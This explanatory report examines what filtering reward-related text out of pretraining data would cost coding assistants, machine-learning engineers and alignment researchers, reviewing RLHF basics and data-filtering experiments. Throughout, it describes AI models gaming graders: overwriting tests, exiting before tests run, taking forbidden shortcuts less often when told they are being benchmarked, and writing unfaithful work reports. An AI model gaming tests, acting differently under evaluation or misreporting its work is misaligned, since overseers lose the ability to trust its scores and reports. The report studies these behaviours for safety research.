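# What AI models would lose as coders, machine-learning engineers and alignment researchers if text about reward were removed from their training data

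## What is reward-related text, and why would a developer remove it?

Reward-related text is the part of a language model's training data that deals with how developers score language models. It includes textbook chapters on reinforcement learning, code that computes a model's score, and reports of models that got good scores by cheating. A model trained on a broad sample of the internet sees a fair amount of this text, so it learns something about how developers train and test models like it. Some AI safety researchers want developers to remove such text before training, which is one use of data filtering. But models also learn useful skills from it. Companies use models to write software, build machine-learning systems and research how to make AI systems behave as intended, and all of this work involves scores and tests to some degree.

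### How a model gets its score

Developers train a large language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes the error in these predictions as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. Reinforcement learning comes later and does not affect that measure. It teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Many developers add a shorter stage between the two, called midtraining, in which the model does the same kind of prediction on a smaller, selected corpus. The models in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment on filtering out text about biological threats, were pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then midtrained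 on 50 billion.

Everything after that is post-training. Developers first show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Then the model produces its own answers, and developers score them and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the reward, and whatever produces it is a grader, which can be a test file, a program or another model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) covers tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a tactful email. In the standard pipeline, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lays it out, developers train a reward model to capture human preferences. They usually start from the fine-tuned assistant and add one layer on top, so that the output is a single number instead of text. They then train the assistant to score well on that number. A common way to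 fit a reward model comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, warns against ranking its datasets by average reward score because the scores have no shared zero point. Anyone who debugs a reward model needs to know facts like this, and an AI model doing that work must have learned them somewhere.

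A grader checks what its designer wrote down, which can differ from what the designer wanted. Reward hacking means getting a high score from a grader without doing what the task was meant to require. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the test file checks 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year passes all three tests, but it contains no rule about leap years and gets 1996 wrong. Reward models have the same weakness, though it is less obvious. *Rufus-Air* makes RLHF its last stage because a learned reward is especially easy to hack, and running it last shortens the time the model spends under pressure to exploit that reward.

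### Explanations, working code and accounts of reward hacking

Reward-related text can be divided into three layers. A filter could remove one and leave the others, and a model would lose different skills with each. The claims below about skills are inferences from what the text contains. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes the layers one at a time.

Explanations are papers, textbooks and blog posts about RLHF, reward models and graders. They cover the Bradley–Terry formula above and the reason for running RLHF last. A model trained without them might still run a training script by imitation, but it would probably be worse at choosing a method or working out why a reward keeps climbing while the answers get worse.

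The working-code layer consists of reward functions, training libraries and test harnesses (programs that run a submission against its tests and record the result). It teaches a model to write and repair such software. It is also the hardest layer to separate from other text, because a harness that scores a language model looks a lot like one that checks a payment system, and the line of code that compares an output with the expected value may be identical in both. A filter aimed at this layer therefore has the greatest risk of collateral loss, meaning harmless text, or the skill it teaches, that is removed along with the target.

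Accounts of reward hacking appear in incident reports, lists of exploits and forum discussions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) is a recent example, a post about an Anthropic model. The grader had flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating, and peralice at first thought the grader had bugs. A closer look showed that the model had reported numbers slightly different from the ones in its code, and that the difference changed what the solution did. A reader of that story learns to compare the claimed values with the code. Without such stories, a model might know what a grader is but be bad at judging whether someone has fooled one.

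Real documents mix the layers. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, explains a training setup, gives enough detail to help a reader rebuild it (103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests), and lists tricks that beat it, such as ending the program before any test runs. A filter that keeps or drops whole documents cannot remove just one layer from such a paper.

### The reason for removal

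A model that knows how its graders work can game them more easily, both in training and in safety tests. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, and found that it increased during parts of the reinforcement learning of o3 and later models. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) trained three families of models on about 106 million tokens describing seven traits of evaluations, and found that they then scored safer on safety benchmarks. The models may have become safer in general, but if they are responding to signs of a test, their scores are a worse guide to how they behave in ordinary use.

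Current models show hints of this. In one trap environment, peralice found that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own audit of the related Mythos 5.2. The audit connected a belief about being tested with a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way those choices went.

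None of this shows that pretraining text is the main source of the problem. OpenAI saw metagaming rise during reinforcement learning, when the model can learn about graders from its own experience. In peralice's test, the prompt included a line announcing the benchmark. A model trained on filtered text would still see that line and would lack only the background on what benchmarks are for.

### An experiment with added documents

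The most direct evidence on reward hacking comes from a January 2025 Anthropic blog post, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking, without demonstrations, makes it hack rewards more. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. One set (149.9 million tokens) described a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, always hacks its reward when it can, and the other (92.3 million tokens) described one in which it never does. They trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited a shortcut to a high score, such as a product review that would look better if it exaggerated.

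These are the results for the two most capable models, an internal one labelled XL and a version of Claude Haiku. "Reward-seeking reasoning" is the share of responses in which the model's private notes discussed maximising reward.

| Model and measure | Before | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
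| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The pattern did not hold for a model labelled L, which did not hack more after training on the "always hacks" documents, and Hu and colleagues could not say why. Flagrant cheating also stayed rare. When they showed Haiku grading code with a flaw that let a submission overwrite its own test, the version trained on the "always hacks" documents tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the baseline.

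Realistic post-training then removed most of the effect. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero or nearly zero. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained under every post-training scheme, though some may be noise. One side experiment suggests that the documents can still affect a model even when its behaviour looks normal. After supervised training had reduced reward-seeking reasoning to very low levels, Hu and colleagues trained the models in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those previously trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward far more often.

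Hu and colleagues ask readers to treat these findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and they say the findings indicate no immediate safety concern for current models. The experiment used many documents in one block at the end of pretraining, which makes their content much more salient than it would be in an ordinary corpus. It also added text, whereas a filter removes it, and removing text may not have the opposite effect of adding it.

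Hu's two sets of documents used words about reward hacking and machine learning at similar rates, but they changed behaviour in opposite directions. The documents' claims mattered most. This is a problem for filtering by topic. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* began with a list of blocked terms and sent any document with two or more of them to a small classifier. A similar filter set to look for reward hacking would throw out both of Hu's sets, including the one that made models hack less. A little evidence does favour filtering by topic, because the "never hacks" documents also raised reward-seeking reasoning in XL, from 0.5% to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward, so a model can apparently pick up the habit of thinking about reward from well-meant text.

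Later work has mostly found limits to what such documents can do. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to make it hack. The documents did not stop the hacking from spreading into broader bad behaviour, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. O'Brien, a researcher at the British non-profit Geodesic Research, reports that adding text about well-behaved AI systems early in training also did not help against the misalignment induced by later fine-tuning on risky advice. These results lower expectations for the benefit of changing pretraining data, but they don't show what happens to a model's skills.

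### Two proposals and their assumptions about cost

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made an early and very broad proposal to remove documents from which a model could learn how it works, or how people align it and detect misalignment. The crude version drops the main alignment forums and the machine-learning section of the largest preprint server, which he guesses would remove about 80% of the material. He argues that deceiving competent overseers takes a lot of specific knowledge, which a model could hardly derive from scratch.

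Millidge expects large safety gains with almost no loss of general capability, mainly because alignment writing is a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens. He is less sure about machine-learning papers, because training on code seems to help general reasoning and high-quality technical papers might do the same. If they do, he would accept the loss. He considers the objection that alignment research assistants need alignment research, and replies that developers can first check the filtered model for safety and then fine-tune it on the missing field. He would still withhold some material, such as exact testing protocols, from those assistants.

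The argument from size works better for general capability than for any particular job, because a thousandth of the corpus may be nearly all a model ever reads about reward models. Hu and colleagues saw most of their change in behaviour within the first 59 million tokens, which is about 0.01% of the 550 billion tokens that EleutherAI's models trained on. Their documents were unusually concentrated, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a small share of the text need not have a small effect.

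Cameron Tice, co-director of Geodesic Research, made a much narrower proposal on 26 November 2026 in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, posted under the name Cam (2026). Tice suggests that before AI companies pretrain a model that could be dangerous, they take out text that describes the particular environments they train models in, the tests they run and the ways they monitor models. The filter would remove details of one company's graders but could leave in a textbook account of RLHF. Tice expects this to make metagaming less useful and to help preserve, in the short term, the ability to catch alignment failures. Tice is confident that the filter would be somewhat useful, but says that the reasons rest heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and wants more experiments before anyone makes formal recommendations.

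This approach assumes that developers can remove specific knowledge from a model without removing general knowledge. There is some early support for this. Tice and colleagues at Geodesic and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained models from scratch without text relevant to subverting oversight, and report that the models kept their general machine-learning knowledge. It is less clear whether the assumption holds for graders, because much of what an engineer knows about them consists of particular cases, and a public benchmark is both a specific evaluation and a tool that machine-learning engineers use every day. Some researchers also argue that a model needs to know about reward hacking to correct itself. Mistakes would be expensive to undo, since changing pretraining data means training a model from scratch. Geodesic Research says leading AI companies have told it that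 changes to midtraining are easier to adopt.

Both proposals could be right about general capability and still weaken specific skills. A model's average score across a wide set of benchmarks might barely change while its ability to repair a broken reward model collapses, because few benchmarks test that ability. Researchers could check this by training two models with the same design, computing budget and post-training, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and giving both the daily tasks of a coding assistant, a machine-learning engineer and an automated alignment researcher (an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments). The comparison would show which skills fall, by how much, and in which of the three jobs. No published experiment appears to have done this for reward-related text.

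## What have filtering experiments shown about lost skill?

Several research groups have filtered subjects other than reward out of pretraining data and measured what their models lost. They removed medicine, weapons-related biology, and general discussion of AI. Most of the filtered models got much worse at the removed subject and showed little or no measurable loss elsewhere.

This is encouraging for filtering, but it applies only partly to text about reward. A developer who removes weapons biology wants the model to be bad at it, so only losses in other subjects count against filtering. An engineer who asks a model to repair a reward model needs the knowledge that the filter targets, so for the three jobs, losing that knowledge counts against filtering too. The published experiments provide a lot of evidence about losses in distant subjects, but much less about losses in subjects close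 to the target.

### Blocklists, classifiers and token filters

A keyword blocklist is the filter that takes the least compute. EleutherAI built one by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A program then searched every document in the corpus for those terms. String search is fast but ignores meaning, so a word like "pathogen" counts the same in a virology paper and a food-safety leaflet.

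A document classifier is a small model that estimates how likely a whole document is to belong to the target. EleutherAI trained the one in its second step on 198,184 labelled documents. The keyword blocklist alone flagged 9.36% of documents in the midtraining data, while the two steps together removed 4.96%, so the classifier kept nearly half of the flagged documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, so a developer has little reason to rely on keywords alone.

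Classifiers can perform better in testing than in use. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that belong to the target) with recall (the share of the target that the filter catches). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, did best at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. But when they added the Sonnet classifier as a second step after the small one, a language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones they had tested the classifiers on.

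A token-level filter acts on individual tokens within a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to label each token as medical or not, and tried two ways of handling the medical ones. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. One of their sample documents, a news story about growing vegetables in water, mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole story, while a token filter can target a few words and keep the rest.

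Token filtering looks useful for papers that mix an explanation of RLHF with a list of exploits. It would probably work less well on code than on a news story, which still makes sense with a few words missing. A model trained on test harnesses with their scoring lines blanked out would learn to write broken test harnesses. Loss masking would keep the program readable, but the model would still be exposed to the text the developer wanted to hide. Rathi and Radford filtered educational web text, so their results don't settle whether the broken code or the exposure would matter more.

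### Benchmark scores and compute slowdown

Researchers usually compare the benchmark scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model. Both models need the same amount of training, so something has to replace the removed text. EleutherAI trained its filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining documents, while Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool. A company that already uses nearly all the good text it can find might not have a larger pool, so part of its model's lost skill would come from replacing the removed text with something less useful.

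Multiple-choice scores can also be misleading. On the biothreat benchmark that EleutherAI used, always choosing the longest of the four options gives 46% accuracy. EleutherAI therefore kept only questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Few benchmarks of harmless skills have been corrected in these ways. A model that has lost knowledge of a subject may keep part of its score by guessing from such patterns, which would make the filter seem to remove less skill than it did.

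Compute slowdown is a finer measure. It starts from the loss, the model's average error in predicting text from some field, which falls as developers spend more computing power on training. Let $L_0(C)$ be the loss of an unfiltered model trained with compute $C$, and $L_f(C)$ the loss of a filtered one. Find the smaller amount $C'$ at which the unfiltered model does equally badly:

$$L_0(C') = L_f(C), \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

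A 30-fold slowdown in medicine means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. A developer can use this figure to estimate how much training the filter has wasted in that field.

Slowdowns are usually much larger than the gaps in loss behind them, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose that ten times more compute cuts the loss by 10%, which is a made-up rate but not an unreasonable one. A 7,000-fold slowdown then corresponds to a loss about 50% higher, a 30-fold slowdown to one about 17% higher, and a twofold slowdown to one only 3% higher. Most benchmarks would not detect a 3% difference, but closing it with more training would take twice the compute.

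### Losses in unrelated subjects

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). EleutherAI's strong filter used only a blocklist and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. On biothreat questions that did not show the answer options, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

EleutherAI then tested whether filtering had hurt other skills, using three tests of everyday reasoning and reading, along with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 topics, minus the four closest to biology. Scores did not drop, even though the filter was deliberately crude because EleutherAI preferred removing too much to letting biothreat text through. The corpus of 550 billion tokens evidently repeats everyday facts often enough that a model can still learn them without a twelfth of the documents.

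Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so Chen and colleagues describe this as removing a third of the model's advantage over chance. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code, and maths results went up or down depending on the threshold. They call the model "medium" in size and do not say what share of the data they removed. The filter left most of the target knowledge in place, so it is less surprising that other skills survived.

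Chen and colleagues' code test is the only programming test in this group of experiments, and it provides little evidence about a coding assistant. They measured perplexity, which is how well the model predicts existing code, but did not have the model write programs and then run them. Text about weapons also contains very little code, whereas a filter for text about graders would have to process code constantly.

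In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed material closer to reward-related text, to test whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. Their blocklist targeted general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which they replaced by repeating documents that had passed the filter. The models again had 6.9 billion parameters. Given written dilemmas with two possible actions, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time before post-training, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

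Tice and colleagues report that their methods lowered average benchmark performance by up to four percentage points. That figure is for models trained on unfiltered data with added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well (about 1% of the total), not for filtering. The table compares the drop in performance from each method after all the models had gone through the same post-training.

| Benchmark | Unfiltered | Filtered | Unfiltered, with synthetic documents throughout |
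|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

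Filtering lowered the average score by about one point, and the synthetic documents lowered it by about four. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only late in training, the average fell by two points. Half of the loss from filtering comes from CUTE, a spelling test with no obvious connection to AI, so ordinary variation between training runs is a plausible explanation. Tice and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so nobody knows whether the one-point drop is real.

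This is still useful evidence for Millidge's claim that a model trained without most writing about AI can keep its general ability. The filter removed a much larger share of the corpus than reward-related text could plausibly make up. However, none of the seven benchmarks measures skill at working on graders.

### Losses close to the target

Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data to see how this affected biology, a neighbouring field they wanted to keep. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest, removing medical tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They report that token filtering caused a slight loss in biology and none in the rest of science or in non-scientific subjects.

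The damage to biology depends on how strict the filter is. Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that caught between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical skill, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. Stricter settings removed more medical skill but also lowered performance overall. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found the same trade-off, with overly aggressive filtering mainly hurting ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to weapons science.

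The measured collateral loss is mostly in subjects close to the one filtered out. For reward-related text, those subjects include software testing and ordinary reinforcement learning, which are part of the work of coding assistants and machine-learning engineers. We can only guess whether the loss there would also be slight. Much depends on how sharply the target is separated from neighboring subjects. Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, but even there, as Rathi and Radford point out, a word like "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security. The vocabulary of graders is more ambiguous, because "reward", "policy", "agent" and "score" all have everyday meanings. Three of them could easily appear together in text about a hotel's loyalty scheme.

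Labelling errors make this harder. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold and flagging far more text, but that brings back the collateral loss. EleutherAI also had a public collection of papers already labelled as relevant to biological threats. A developer filtering reward-related text would first have to decide whether, say, a tutorial on unit tests counts as reward-related, and reasonable engineers would disagree.

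The medical models also became worse at making distinctions within medicine. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. These classifiers separated medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but in filtered models they were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. If the same thing happened with reward-related text, a filtered model might recognise that a question concerns a grader but be unable to tell a noisy grader from an exploited one. Nobody has tested this, but an engineer would quickly notice the problem, because the two faults need different repairs.

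The nearest result for text about AI safety is still the experiment by Geodesic and Redwood, which O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover described in a 2026 post. General machine-learning knowledge survived their filter, but that category is broad, and a model could answer most questions about neural networks correctly while knowing very little about reward models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering was also effective and selective in protein models, though not necessarily durable against later fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic expect the method to extend to misbehaviour by AI, as do Rathi and Radford. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe effective strategies for reward hacking, and Rathi and Radford mention material on alignment and evaluation.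 These are proposals for later work, and neither team measured how such a filter would affect a model's engineering skills.

### How much harmless text would a filter remove?

A rare target makes even an accurate filter wasteful. Take a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and suppose that 0.05% of it, or 5 billion tokens, is reward-related. (This share is an assumption for the sake of the sum.) Suppose also that the filter catches 90% of the target and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In billions of tokens, it removes

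$$0.90 \times 5 \;+\; 0.01 \times 9{,}995 \;=\; 4.5 + 99.95 \;\approx\; 104$$

About 96% of the removed text is harmless. The filter wrongly removes only 1% of harmless tokens, but there are about 2,000 harmless tokens for every reward-related one. To reduce the harmless share to half, the developer would have to cut that error rate to about 0.045%, or roughly one harmless token in 2,200.

For the same reason, a classifier with a high F1 score on a test set may still filter a training corpus badly. If half the documents in the test set are reward-related, a classifier with 94% precision and 94% recall wrongly flags 6% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates on the 10-trillion-token corpus, it would remove about 600 billion harmless tokens to catch 4.7 billion reward-related ones. A developer would raise the threshold to avoid this, and the classifier would then miss more of the reward-related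 text.

104 billion tokens is only about 1% of the corpus. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* and in the study by Tice and colleagues removed a share eight or nine times as large, with little or no visible effect on general benchmarks. If the wrongly flagged text were a random sample of the corpus, losing it would hardly matter.

### Why an average can hide the damage

Most of the documents a filter wrongly flags resemble its target, and for reward-related text they come from a few fields. Papers on reinforcement learning for robots or board games use the same words and mathematics as papers on RLHF. Writing on software testing also discusses harnesses, pass rates and programs that satisfy a test without doing the job. Psychologists write about reward and reinforcement in people and animals. Economists study what happens when employees are paid for a measurable result and learn to produce the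 measurement instead, which is close to reward hacking.

Suppose these four fields make up 2% of the corpus, or 200 billion tokens, and 80% of the false alarms fall there. The filter then removes about 80 billion tokens from these fields, or 40% of their text, and about 0.2% of everything else. The 2% and 80% are invented, but the calculation shows how a filter that removes 1% of a corpus can remove a large part of a particular field.

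A model's score on a general benchmark would barely change if it lost one subject. MMLU has 57 topics. If a model's score on one of them fell from 53% to the 25% expected from guessing, and the topics counted equally, the overall score would drop by half a point, to 52.5%. Averaged with six other benchmarks, as in the table above, the change would be 0.07 points, and rounding would hide it. Researchers could therefore accurately report "no significant drop" for a model that had lost an entire subject.

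Publishing scores by topic would help and would take almost no work. MMLU has topics in machine learning, psychology and economics, and both EleutherAI and Tice and colleagues have released their models, so an outside researcher could run the comparison without training anything. The model filtered for discussion of AI would be the more interesting one to test. However, the machine-learning topic has only about a hundred questions, so the test would detect a collapse but miss a moderate decline. MMLU also has no topic on software testing.

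Some of the removed knowledge may also be replaceable. A model that has read less about test harnesses can still learn the general idea of checking an output from the harnesses left in its training data. Losing 40% of a field may do little harm if the field contains thousands of near-identical tutorials, but losing the only clear account of an unusual failure could do more, even if it is a few thousand tokens long. Token counts don't reflect this difference, which is a good reason to test skills directly.

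### Short tests and long jobs

All the tests described so far are short. EleutherAI skipped instruction tuning because its models only needed to answer single questions, not act as chatbots or agents. Tice and colleagues' models could not handle tool use or long tasks, and were not post-trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which is now common at leading companies. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues tested theirs with multiple-choice questions and perplexity. None of these experiments had a filtered model work in a codebase for hours, build a training system or carry out a research project, and none used a model near the current frontier.

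Small losses in accuracy can compound over a long task. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error in about 61% of attempts. At 98% per step, it does so in only 36%. A one-point difference, which looks like noise in a benchmark table, would therefore reduce the model's successes by two-fifths. This calculation assumes that the model never notices or fixes a mistake. Real agents often do, usually by running tests and reading the results, so a coding agent that had become worse at tests in particular might also become less able to recover from its mistakes.

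Filtering could cost larger models either more skill or less. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, which suggests that larger models lose more of the target skill. They also warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. In the corpus above, a filter that removes 90% of reward-related text still leaves 500 million tokens of it, more than eight times the 59 million tokens that produced most of the change in Hu's experiment. Those tokens would be scattered among 10 trillion others, though, and nobody has measured how much a frontier model learns from text spread that thinly.

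## What would a coding assistant lose?

A coding assistant would probably lose very little in everyday programming and more in work that involves designing or judging tests. This estimate is based on the tasks a coding assistant does and how much of that work uses knowledge of graders.

### Which tasks use reward-related text

The table sorts common tasks by the layer of reward-related text they draw on. The last column is an inference from the content of each task, assuming a filter that removes little besides reward-related text.

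| Task | Layer it draws on | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adding features, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), explaining code | None | None |
| Debugging | Almost none | Very small |
| Writing ordinary tests | Working code, which overlaps with test code | Small, unless the filter also removes test code |
| Writing tests that a shortcut cannot pass | Working code, accounts of reward hacking | Moderate |
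| Reviewing code that treats its test cases specially | Accounts of reward hacking | Moderate |
| Building scripts that score a model's output | Working code, explanations | Large |

As an example of the fourth row, a better test for the earlier leap-year task would pick several hundred years at random and compare the program's answers with those of a standard calendar library. An assistant that has read about hard-coded answers might think of this sooner, but it could also learn it from ordinary writing on software testing. Programmers worried about weak tests long before language models existed. In mutation testing, for example, they break a program on purpose and check that at least one test fails. Most writing on software testing never mentions reward, so a careful filter would keep it.

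There is some evidence that unfiltered models can catch cheating when they review code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. A language model acting as judge was highly effective at spotting the cheating in unambiguous cases, a baseline that a filtered reviewer would have to match.

A second result suggests that written descriptions of failures help a reviewer. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied false or unsupported claims in the reports that agents write about their own work. They sorted known cases into eleven subtypes and built a detector around that list, using GPT-6 Astra. On 419 real reports, the detector reached an F1 score of 93%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored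 about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector also followed a more careful procedure, so the list may not account for the whole difference. The descriptions were in the detector's instructions, so a model can benefit from them without having learned them in pretraining.

### A test file and a grader script

The bigger danger for a coding assistant is that a filter aimed at graders will remove ordinary test code. Here is a short unit test, a program that checks one small part of another program:

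```python
from leap import is_leap

CASES = [(1900, False), (1996, True), (2023, False)]

def test_is_leap():
    for year, expected in CASES:
        assert is_leap(year) == expected
```

And here is a grader that a developer could use to train a model on the same problem:

```python
from submission import is_leap

CASES = [(1900, False), (1996, True), (2023, False)]

def reward():
    passed = [is_leap(year) == expected for year, expected in CASES]
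    return sum(passed) / len(passed)
```

Both files import a function that someone else wrote, run it on the same three years and compare each answer with an expected value. The only substantive difference is how they report the result. The unit test stops with an error at the first wrong answer, while the grader returns the fraction of correct answers, so a program that gets two of the three years right scores 0.67.

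A keyword filter that blocks "reward" would remove the grader and keep the unit test. If the programmer had called the function `score`, the filter would keep both. Adding "score" and "submission" to the blocklist would remove the renamed grader, but also the scripts that universities use to mark programming homework. Requiring two blocked terms, as EleutherAI did, would reduce such false positives but would keep this grader if "reward" were its only blocked word.

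A classifier uses the whole file, so it would do better on a long script that also loads a language model and a training library. These two files contain almost no evidence except the function's name, so the classification would depend on how people labelled similar files in the training data. If they labelled every program that returns a pass rate as a grader, the classifier would also remove programs that mark homework or judge programming contests. The second file is a grader because a training program uses the number it returns as a reward, and the code for that is usually in another file. A classifier that processed the whole repository might find that code, but it would need more computation.

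Sometimes even the whole repository would not help. The coding benchmark SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem pairs a bug report with the tests that came with the human programmers' fix. Some tests fail until someone fixes the bug, and others check that the fix broke nothing else. The programmers wrote these tests to maintain their own software, and SWE-bench later used them as graders. A filter that removed every file anyone has used to grade a model would therefore remove parts of well-known Python projects' test suites.

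People also test graders with ordinary software methods. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) fuzzes graders before any model trains on them, feeding them large numbers of generated inputs to find faults. *Gaia2* (2026), an agent benchmark, checked its grader with what it calls "unit" tests. Each test altered a correct sequence of actions in a way that should or should not change the grader's verdict, then checked whether the verdict changed. An agent had already learned to fool an early version of the grader during training. A coding assistant may be asked to do this kind of work, and most of the skill involved is normal software testing.

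### Does coding skill depend on knowing exploits?

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI wrote a grader vulnerable to each type, as well as a secure grader. A solution that passed the weak grader but failed the secure one was a possible hack. Every problem came with a hint from which a model could in principle work out the grader's weakness.

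EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, mainly using the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that overstates the hacking, because some weak graders accepted buggy programs that weren't hacks.

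EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Knowing how to cheat a test evidently does not determine how often a model will do it, which weakens the case for removing the knowledge to change the behaviour.

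Models also seem to cheat sometimes without thinking about cheating. In a second set of experiments, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early point in training, the reasoning contained none of these words in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits. Later the share fell to 16.7% of 192. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking "accidental". A model that had never read about reward hacking could presumably find the same solutions by accident, and reinforcement learning would then reward it for them.

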